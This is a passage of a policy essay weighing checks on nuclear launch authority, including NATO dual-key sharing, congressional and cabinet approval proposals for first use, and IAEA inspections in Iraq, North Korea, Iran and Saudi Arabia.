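An enemy may doubt that two frightened governments would agree in time. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball wrote in 1989 that it was hard to imagine a decision-making system more complex than NATO's, or less able to work quickly. The bases are also easy to find, and the Heritage Foundation (2026) warns that missiles, cyberattacks or sabotage could put them out of action early in a war. These weaknesses are good reasons not to rely on shared bombs alone, but they are less serious for NATO because American submarines provide a backup. A new nuclear state with a dual key on its only weapons would have no such backup.

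Hosts also accept a danger they only partly control, because an enemy might attack the bases whether or not the host wanted to use the bombs. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove the American weapons. A government that needs to reassure its voters may settle for the appearance of a veto. During the Thor negotiations, for example, British officials asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

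An owner that bases nuclear weapons on another country's territory creates a risk that they will be seized. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut off mains power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander, whom they accused of taking part. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs there. Coded locks would make a stolen bomb very hard to use quickly, but a government that held one for months could try to get around the lock or extract the nuclear material. A dual key is therefore weakest when the host's leader is willing to fight the owner's guards.

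### Does sharing break the treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and forbids other members to receive them. Critics argue that training Belgian or German pilots to drop American bombs prepares for such a transfer.

The United States answers that no transfer takes place in peacetime, and that if NATO decided to go to war "the treaty would no longer be controlling". The drafting history partly supports this position. Kristensen and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union made clear in 1966 that it did not object to allied consultation and planning, while the United States promised never to give up its veto over its own weapons. The two governments then wrote the treaty's first two articles together, so that NATO's existing arrangements could continue but West Germany would get no control over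 nuclear weapons.

Other countries that joined the treaty did not take part in that bargain, and they can fairly object to an exception that takes effect when war starts. Over the past decade, Russia has repeatedly accused NATO of breaking the treaty. But when Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would place weapons in Belarus, he cited the American practice as a precedent and said that Russia could do the same "without violating our obligations".

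## Should a second official or a legislature have to approve first use?

A government that hosts another country's nuclear bombs can refuse to fly them, but it cannot stop the owner from using its other nuclear weapons. Any check on those has to come from within the owner's country. Since at least the early 1970s, American scientists, lawyers and members of Congress have proposed giving someone besides the president a say in whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of their plans cover only first use, when there is usually time to consult someone else. They exclude retaliation because a president under attack may have less than ten minutes to decide.

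### Asking Congress

Congress has voted only once on who may order a nuclear strike. In April 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed an amendment banning the use of nuclear weapons "without the prior explicit authorization of the Congress" unless enemy nuclear weapons were already in the air or had exploded. The Senate rejected it 68 to 10. The law professor Dakota Rudesill thinks, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, that the vote is weak evidence of whether such a law would be constitutional. The amendment also dealt with conventional forces, some senators wanted a separate bill on nuclear weapons, and 22 did not vote.

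Fulbright got the idea from the Federation of American Scientists, which had drafted its own bill. Under the plan, unless Congress had declared war, a committee of congressional leaders would have had to agree before the president could use nuclear weapons first. A committee could meet in secret and decide within hours, which would be hard for all 535 members of Congress. The federation's director, Jeremy Stone, was still arguing for the plan in the 1980s. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let part of Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Critics thought the committee would be another legislative veto, while defenders thought nuclear war justified a small exception.

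According to *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter, 2023), Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution suggested something similar in 2016. The president would need the votes of at least four of six congressional leaders: the Speaker, the Senate's president pro tempore, and each party's leader in each house. But a president whose party controls Congress would already have allies in four of those posts.

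Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, returned to the idea of requiring approval from the whole Congress. They first introduced their bill in 2016, with the support of William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense. Perry said he had never faced, or been able to imagine, a situation in which he would recommend a nuclear first strike (The Intercept, 2016). The current version, the U.S. Senate bill *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would forbid spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

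The bill counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Missiles still in flight have arguably not struck anyone, so this wording might forbid a launch before they land. The two officials don't have to name the attacker, so after a Russian strike a president could apparently attack North Korea without asking Congress.

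### A certificate from the cabinet

*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Representative Scott Peters, another Democrat, would require much less. The defence secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders, at most seven days before the strike, that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders could not block the strike. No certificate would be needed in a declared war, in response to a nuclear attack, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario".

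The bill defines that last exception broadly, as any case in which American sensors detect a missile, nuclear or not, heading for the United States or an ally. Read literally, it would let the president skip the certificate if sensors detected an Iranian missile with a conventional warhead heading for Turkey, a NATO member.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman doubted that disobedience was a reliable safeguard. In 2017 they proposed that two officials certify a president's order to use nuclear weapons, except "under conditions of enemy attack". The defence secretary would confirm that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. Officers would no longer have to judge whether an order was lawful.

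None of these certificates covers whether the strike is wise. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, prefers this plan to the others but accepts that both officials might certify an order they thought unwise.

Betts and Waxman wanted a president to adopt their plan by executive order, which would be quick. But a president can cancel an executive order at any time, even orally and in secret, as Rudesill points out, so the plan would restrain a president only while that president accepted it.

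### Approvers the president cannot dismiss

The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund and her colleagues proposed choosing the approvers from the presidential line of succession. The president would still give the order, but the Pentagon's command centre would carry it out only if the vice president and the Speaker of the House agreed. These two officials would judge whether the order was genuine and legal. Unlike a defence secretary, neither can be fired by the president, and the Speaker often belongs to the other party.

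Jonas and McWhorter object to giving the Speaker a role because they fear leaks and party politics. They would instead require the agreement of the vice president and the defence secretary. If the defence secretary were unavailable, the deputy would decide, and if the deputy were also unavailable, the Secretary of State would. Acting officials could not take part, which would have excluded Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January 2021.

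The article also proposes barring the president from firing anyone for refusing, but its draft law contains no such ban. The draft also lets the president act alone if there is "convincing evidence" that an enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack. It doesn't require anyone else to find the evidence convincing, and a frightened or deluded president might be convinced easily.

### Making the president stop and think

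The most famous suggestion came from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, in a 1981 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He proposed putting the launch codes in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife and follow the president everywhere. To start a nuclear war, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified and told him the president might never push the button.

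Nobody has tried Fisher's plan, and he was mainly making a point about how remote the victims seem. The plan gives nobody a veto, since the volunteer does not decide anything. It might stop a president who had not thought about what he was ordering, but a cruel one could go ahead. It would also hinder retaliation.

Other proposals call for discussion before a nuclear strike. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, recommend better procedures for deliberating inside the government and for consulting Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*. Rudesill would put such a process into law, modeled on the rules for covert operations. If no attack were imminent, senior officials would have to examine non-nuclear options before the president could order a strike.

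Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked in Bill Clinton's White House, want a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before first use. They argue in *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* that a president who talked only to the executive branch might hear from nobody but "yes" men and women. Consultation would slow an impulsive president and warn other people, but a determined president could listen and still give the order.

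### Promising not to go first

A government could also rule out first use altogether. China and India have promised this, though India's promise has exceptions for chemical and biological attacks. A promise by itself does little to restrain a leader, who can break or withdraw it. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

A no-first-use policy restrains a leader more if it changes how weapons are stored and which strikes are planned. Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems makes a sudden first strike difficult, and planners who expect only to retaliate may not prepare many first-strike options. Putting the policy into law would also help, because an order to strike first would then be illegal and officers would have a clear reason to refuse it.

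The main objection is that the threat of first use deters non-nuclear attacks. Singh's example is the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might respond to chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. A law against first use would have made that threat hard to believe. But the administration had already privately decided against using nuclear weapons, so the law would have weakened only a bluff. Historians disagree about whether the bluff worked.

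Barack Obama considered a no-first-use policy and rejected it. The Maine Wire (2024) reported that in December 2024 Markey and Lieu asked Joe Biden to announce that no president would strike first without authorisation from Congress. Biden did not, and Donald Trump could have cancelled such a policy a few weeks later.

### The false alarm

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any missile lands. If the warning is false, the launch is a mistaken first use. Almost every plan for a second approver exempts launch on warning because there is so little time, even though a panicky president would be under the most pressure then.

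Perry and the arms control expert Tom Collina would instead remove the pressure to decide quickly, by ending the option of launching on warning and taking land-based missiles off alert so that nobody could fire them within minutes. They argue that deterrence does not need an immediate response, and American submarines could still retaliate after an attack.

Greg Weaver, the former nuclear planner, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. The Minuteman missiles' guidance systems were built to run all the time and often fail when technicians restart them. And if both the United States and Russia did so, each might race to get its missiles ready again in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

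These are serious objections to switching the missiles off, but a president could leave them on and still give up launching on warning. American policy already comes close to this. Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Another idea is for the president to decide during an attack but set a later hour for the launch, though she thinks the military is unlikely to accept it. As with no first use, a written policy alone would not bind a president who changed his mind.

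### Few votes, many uneasy voters

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026, and no president is known to have adopted one.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu (S. 192 and H.R. 669) | Introduced in January 2025 and sent to committee. The House version was still there in July 2026 |
| Peters (H.R. 3564) | Introduced in May 2025. Still in committee at the start of September 2026 |
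| Betts and Waxman, Gronlund, Jonas and McWhorter, Moniz and Nunn | Published proposals only |
| Perry and Collina | Published proposal only. Launching on warning remains an option |

The dates for the two House bills come from PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* and its tracker page for Peters's bill. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

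Support for these bills comes almost entirely from Democrats. In the Congress of 2017 to 2019, the Markey–Lieu bill had 81 House co-sponsors, 80 of them Democrats, and neither house voted on it. The Iran war won Peters's bill some support, including from Representative Gabe Vasquez, who backed it in April 2026 to keep the president from escalating the war with a nuclear strike (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, 2026). But a president would probably veto any of these bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

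A vote in Congress may not change much unless it is legally binding. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, for a resolution ordering American troops out of the war with Iran. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war continued (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*).

In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. The poll predates the Iran war, and discomfort with sole authority doesn't imply support for a particular bill or opposition to nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans were willing to support a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that killed 100,000 civilians, if it saved American troops. A president who ordered an illegal first strike might therefore face less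 political backlash than reformers hope.

### Who has the constitutional power?

The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, pay for the armed forces and make rules for them. Supporters of the Markey–Lieu bill argue that a nuclear first strike starts a war, so the decision belongs to Congress.

Singh doubts that Congress can go this far. It could refuse to buy nuclear weapons, but telling the president which existing ones to use looks like commanding the forces. The Articles of Confederation, which came before the Constitution, gave Congress the power of "directing their operations". The framers of the Constitution kept the power to make rules but left that phrase out, which suggests that they meant the president to direct operations.

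Rudesill replies that Congress already regulates other secret and urgent security decisions, including covert operations and foreign intelligence surveillance. Under a test from a 1952 Supreme Court case, a president's power is also weakest when he acts against a law Congress has passed. That helps the reformers, but it does not settle whether this particular law would be valid.

Knight-Boyle objects that requiring a second approval from a cabinet member would give an unelected official a veto over an elected president. Singh replies that the officials would only certify facts about the order, not share the decision. That limit makes the plan easier to defend in court but weaker as a safeguard, because an official who can check only an order's legality has no formal right to stop a legal but terrible one.

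The courts have often avoided disputes over war powers, and no judge could rule in the few minutes before a launch. The officers at the command centre, and whichever lawyers they could reach, would have to decide whether the law was binding. None of the bills would add a technical barrier to a launch, and the weapons are already paid for and the crews on duty, so a ban on spending would work mainly by making the order illegal. Gronlund's plan would be harder to ignore, because the command centre would be waiting for two more people to approve the order before sending it.

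### A war that has already begun

First use is easiest to define when there is no war, and the proposals differ widely once one has begun. Suppose a president wanted to use a nuclear weapon against Pickaxe Mountain in the undeclared war with Iran:

| Proposal | What the president would need |
|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu | A declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike |
| Peters | The defence secretary's certificate, unless a missile was heading for the United States or a listed ally |
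| Betts and Waxman | Certificates from the defence secretary and attorney general, unless the fighting counted as "conditions of enemy attack" |
| Gronlund and colleagues | The agreement of the vice president and the Speaker |
| Jonas and McWhorter | The agreement of the vice president and defence secretary |

Markey and Lieu's rule is the strictest. Because Congress has not declared war since 1942, the rule would prevent first use in the undeclared wars that presidents usually fight. Knight-Boyle thinks this could cause serious constitutional problems, because the president's claim to direct the forces is strongest once fighting has started. Betts and Waxman's exception is too permissive. Iranian attacks on American bases, for example, might be enough to remove the check in the middle of a war, when an unjustified order is most likely.

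### Delay and decapitation

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark makes the fullest case against limits. She argues that war often demands speed and secrecy, which one person can provide and Congress can't. An enemy may attack if it thinks the United States will hesitate. Singh fears a deadlock in which one house authorises a strike and the other refuses.

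This is a good argument against requiring approval from all of Congress during a crisis, but a weaker one against requiring it from a single official. Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, replies that a defence secretary will almost certainly be reachable. The delay from a short telephone call would matter only if the president had to strike first within minutes, for instance to destroy missiles that an enemy was about to launch, which is also when a mistake would be easiest to make.

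Knight-Boyle warns that the country could be unable to respond if an enemy killed the second approver, or if the approver and the president disagreed. That is a problem for plans that require approval for every launch, but nearly all the plans above let the president retaliate alone after a nuclear attack. A conventional attack that killed the approver would be harder to handle, which is why Jonas and McWhorter name substitutes.

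### What is an approver worth?

The benefit depends mostly on who the approver is. Suppose the president has a 0.1% chance per year of giving an unjustified order that nothing else would stop. An independent approver who blocks 80% of such orders would cut the annual risk to 0.02%, while a loyalist who blocks 20% would cut it to 0.08%. Over 50 years, the risk from the United States alone would be 4.9% with no approver, 3.9% with the loyalist and 1% with the independent approver.

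An approver may also wrongly block a justified order, or be asleep or out of contact when it comes. Say that this happens to 10% of justified orders, whether or not the approver is a loyalist. If two approvers both have to agree and decide independently, the results are:

| Approvers | Unjustified orders that get through | Justified orders blocked or late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One loyalist | 80% | 10% |
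| Two loyalists | 64% | 19% |
| One independent | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent | 4% | 19% |

These figures are illustrative. Two approvers who heard the same briefing would not be fully independent, so the second would add less than the table shows. But one independent approver stops far more unjustified orders than two loyalists and delays fewer justified ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often first use is justified. The independent approver lowers the yearly chance of an unjustified launch by 0.08 percentage points. If blocking a justified strike did as much harm as an unjustified launch, the approver would do more good than harm as long as justified orders came less than once in 125 years. For the loyalist, the limit would be once in 500 years. If a blocked strike did ten times as much harm, those limits would become once in 1,250 years and once in 5,000 years.

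No president has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and Perry could not imagine a good reason to use them first, so cases that justify first use are probably very rare. But the record cannot prove this, because even if such a case arose every 125 years on average, there would be about a 53% chance of seeing none in 80 years. The calculation also leaves out Whitlark's main worry, that an enemy might attack because it thought the approver would refuse. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that shared control makes nuclear threats less believable, which is somewhat reassuring.

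Presidents can also choose their approvers. Singh expects that such a rule might lead them to appoint "hacks, relatives and so on" as defence secretary or attorney general. The Senate could reject them, but it might not if the president's party controls it. A president could also dismiss an official who refused. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson and his deputy refused and left office, and the third official in line fired the prosecutor that evening.

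Singh thinks the example still favours a second approver, because the scandal badly weakened Nixon and the threat of a similar one might deter a president from giving the order. That threat would probably deter a president who cared about his future, but it would work less well on one who thought he had none. The vice president and the Speaker are better approvers than cabinet members in this respect, because a president can't quickly replace them.

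### Would allies build their own bombs?

Whitlark's objection about allies is directly relevant to proliferation. The United States promises to defend countries such as Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If these allies came to doubt that a president could keep this promise, they might build their own nuclear weapons, and each country that did so would add another leader with launch authority.

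If a new arsenal carried the same 0.1% yearly risk, one ally building a bomb would add more risk than an independent American approver removed. The reform would still reduce total risk if it had less than an 80% chance of causing an ally to build one, or less than a 20% chance if the approver were a loyalist. Requiring the vice president's approval seems unlikely to drive Japan to build a bomb. Allies also have reason to worry about an erratic president who can act alone, and Whitlark herself notes that Trump's remarks about American guarantees made them nervous. A complete ban on first use is more likely to alarm them, because some rely on the threat of first use to deter a large conventional attack.

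Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet designed an alternative to sole authority that lowers the risk of nuclear use without unacceptable drawbacks. She suggests that sole authority may be the best way to control nuclear weapons while they exist, and that the only real solution is to eliminate them. The Federation of American Scientists published her study about half a century after drafting its own bill for a committee.

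Every proposal has serious drawbacks, but so does sole authority, and the comparison should include both. For a first strike with no attack under way, requiring approval from someone the president cannot dismiss looks better than requiring none, unless justified first use is much more common than anyone has shown. Certification by a loyal defence secretary would add fairly little protection.

### A second approver in a dictatorship

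The same rule would be easy to copy but very hard to make work, because the approver must be able to refuse without losing his job, or at least without being killed. If Kim Jong Un named a second official, that official would know how Kim had punished others who displeased him. If the official blocked only 2% of unjustified orders, a 0.1% yearly risk of unjustified first use would fall to 0.098%.

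Knight-Boyle worries that even the American safeguards may depend on a working democracy, since a government that ignores laws and customs could also ignore the safeguards. Personalist regimes normally ignore such limits. The ruler can change the approval rule, replace the approver or threaten the approver's family, and nobody outside the country could check whether the rule existed.

Such a ruler also has good reasons to refuse a real check. Plotters planning a coup might first bribe or capture an official who could block a launch. An enemy might think that killing that official would prevent a launch.

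Requiring a second official's approval is more promising in a dictatorship with a strong party. One of the colleagues who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, might have refused a bad order. China's leadership was also more collective before Xi Jinping's purges.

Suppose five of today's nuclear states, the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel, each had an independent approver who blocked 80% of unjustified orders, and the other four changed nothing. With the earlier figure of 0.1% per leader, the 50-year risk would fall from 36% to 22%, and the other four states would account for about four-fifths of the remaining risk. If six more states then acquired nuclear weapons without any such check, the risk would rise to 42%, above the original 36%.

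## Can international oversight keep the bomb from dangerous leaders?

A dictator is unlikely to accept needing a second person's approval to launch, so other governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons away from such rulers. In the earlier calculation, this would limit *N*, the number of nuclear-armed states, but would not reduce *p*, the yearly risk from each leader who already has the bomb.

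### The plan for a world authority

The most ambitious plan dates from 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on how the world might control atomic energy. Most of the ideas came from a group of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company. The group included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

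The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, rejected letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection. Reactors and bombs need much the same materials and equipment, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The report also questioned whether good scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Governments could keep safer activities, such as medical research. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would break the rules, whatever its owner said it was for.

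Under this plan, no leader would have had a nuclear weapon. A reckless leader could still have seized the authority's plants in his country, but other countries would have known and had time to react before he could build many bombs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. In June 1946 he called for swift punishment of any state that broke the rules. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Acheson thought this was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war.

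The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreigners and gave up its own programme. The Soviet Union would also have had no veto over punishment by a council in which the United States had far more friends. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, then discussing controls. The United States would not give up its weapons in return for only a promise.

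In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. A milder plan might have failed too, because in August 1945 Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

### What inspectors check

The system that exists today is close to the one Acheson's consultants rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them. Each may run its own reactors and even enrich uranium, but has to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The agency calls these checks "safeguards". They work roughly as follows:

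1. The government declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
2. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits.
3. If the figures or the government's answers do not add up, the agency's board of 35 governments can find the state in breach and report it to the Security Council.
4. The council can demand cooperation, impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes it.

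The accounting in the second step rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can measure material perfectly inside miles of pipes. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb might need about 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium that bombs need. If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

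These rules cover materials, and inspectors apply them to cautious democracies and personalist dictatorships alike. The treaty has no provision for assessing who would control a bomb or whether that person is fit to. This is probably unavoidable, since American psychiatrists disagree about whether they may assess even their own president from a distance, and governments would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors assess their leaders.

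The system also does not govern launch decisions in states that already have the bomb. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian plants they have offered. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. The five recognised powers, which have the most nuclear weapons, are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so they hold the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

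### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq showed how a government could pass inspections and still work on a bomb. Throughout the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash project to take highly enriched fuel from its research reactors and make one bomb before inspectors noticed. The Gulf War stopped the work, and inspectors with much wider powers then uncovered the secret programme.

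The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that the IAEA finalised in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group, the protocol lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. They can also visit at short notice, take environmental samples over a wide area and ask to enter undeclared sites. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, but 144 states have ratified one.

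North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government refused and in March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty and that only one day of the notice period remained. It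 tested a bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors can warn other governments, but cannot make them act. In North Korea, inspectors found the discrepancy within months, but the Security Council did not punish the withdrawal and imposed broad sanctions only after the test. China, which has a veto, did not want its neighbour to collapse.

In Iraq in 2003 the problem was the reverse, because the inspectors were right but could not persuade the United States government, whose distrust of Saddam Hussein outweighed its trust in them. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators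 searched the country for more than a year and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

### Whether to bomb China

Governments take their judgement of a leader into account when they consider using force. In 1963 John F. Kennedy was very worried about a Chinese bomb in the hands of Mao Zedong, who had talked calmly about losing half of humanity. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

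The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found in declassified files that American officials considered air strikes, sabotage and raids by agents from Taiwan against China's nuclear plants. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, opposed all of these. He expected China to be cautious with a small arsenal that the United States could easily destroy. A strike would at best put the known plants out of action for perhaps four or five years, and there might be others the Americans did not know about. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

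China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium, so a strike based on their estimates might have missed the most important facilities. Mao never used a nuclear weapon, and in hindsight the decision not to strike looks right. But Kennedy's fear was not foolish, and the Cultural Revolution soon put control of China's weapons in doubt.

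### Israel's raid on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Saddam Hussein would not hesitate to use atomic bombs against Israeli cities. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may not have slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to notice any attempt. Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 article in *International Security* that Iraq's weapons programme had lacked direction before the raid, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to fund a determined, secret one.

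Defenders of the raid reply that a working reactor might have given Saddam plutonium by 1990, and that enrichment was a slower and harder route. Neither side can test what would have happened without the raid. A second case gives some support to such attacks. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria is not known to have tried again. But Syria had little money or expertise of its own, and civil war broke out there four years later.

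### What inspectors can still see in Iran

Iran is the largest test of preventive force so far. Under a 2015 agreement with six other governments, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 while Iran was complying, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment that the agreement had required. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had therefore lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and could not recover this knowledge. The agency had thus lost some of its knowledge of Iran's program before the bombing.

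On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The 12-day campaign, which the United States joined, destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

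Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors back into undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted that the IAEA stopped all verification in Iran for a time after the second war began on 28 February 2026. As of November, the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

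| Subject | What the IAEA could verify in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Inspectors had access |
| Bombed nuclear sites | No access since June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Not verified since the 2025 strikes |
| Centrifuge stocks | Reliable count lost in 2022 |
| Undeclared activity | No credible assurance that there was none |

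The 60% uranium matters most. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* (2026) puts the missing stock at 440.9 kg. At 60% purity it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for between ten and eleven bombs at the agency's figure of 25 kg per bomb. It would probably need a little more enrichment first. Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 988 of the others to reach 60%, and only four more to reach the 90% that weapons designers prefer.

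Some of this uranium may be under rubble. The IAEA has identified the tunnels at Isfahan as a storage site for it, but cannot confirm how much is there now.

Some of Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out are reasonable. *Trump Threatens New Military Action Against Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said letting them into damaged sites "could mean handing sensitive information to its enemies". A government that expects more bombing has reason to hide what survived the last attack. Iran also accused the IAEA of giving Israel and the United States information for the strikes, but offered no evidence. But the treaty has no wartime exception, and a government building a bomb would want the same secrecy.

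### Delay or encouragement?

The strikes almost certainly delayed any Iranian bomb. They wrecked the main enrichment plants, and at the start of 2026 Davenport saw no sign that Iran was restarting enrichment. There is no public confirmation that Iran's leaders have decided to build a weapon.

Iran's leaders now have more reason to want a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) reports a growing debate in Tehran over whether to build nuclear weapons, and another over whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Iran left, it would follow North Korea's route, but after two bombing campaigns and with a uranium stock that nobody outside the country can locate.

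A strike can delay a bomb but also make a government more likely to build one, and the second effect can easily cancel out the first. Suppose that without a strike, a government has a 30% chance of building a bomb, which would take two years. Over the next 20 years, the expected time with a new nuclear-armed leader is 30% of 18 years, or 5.4 years. If a strike adds three years to the work, a government that goes ahead has the bomb for only 15 of the 20 years. But if the strike also raises the chance of going ahead to 36%, the expected time is still 5.4 years. With a ten-year delay, the chance would have to rise to about 68% to cancel the benefit.

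These inputs are invented, and repeated strikes could lengthen the delay. But each new round of bombing is another war, which kills people and risks a leader under pressure using nuclear weapons, as many people feared Trump might in 2026. A short delay is most useful if governments use it to negotiate a lasting agreement. By early December the United States and Iran had not reached one.

The loss of inspections also makes it harder to judge whether to bomb Iran again. Before June 2025 the agency could report how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. Israel and the United States now depend more on their own intelligence, which was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003, so they may bomb a programme that does not exist or miss a real one.

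### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

While fighting to stop Iran's nuclear programme, the Trump administration agreed to help Saudi Arabia start a civil one. The two governments signed the agreement in July 2026. It bears directly on the argument about single leaders, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman dominates the Saudi state and has said that it would get a bomb if Iran did.

Earlier American governments had asked Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates took on both commitments for its own American agreement, and people in the field call this combination the "gold standard". The Saudi agreement requires neither. A separate inspection agreement between the two governments, which the IAEA would carry out, takes the protocol's place:

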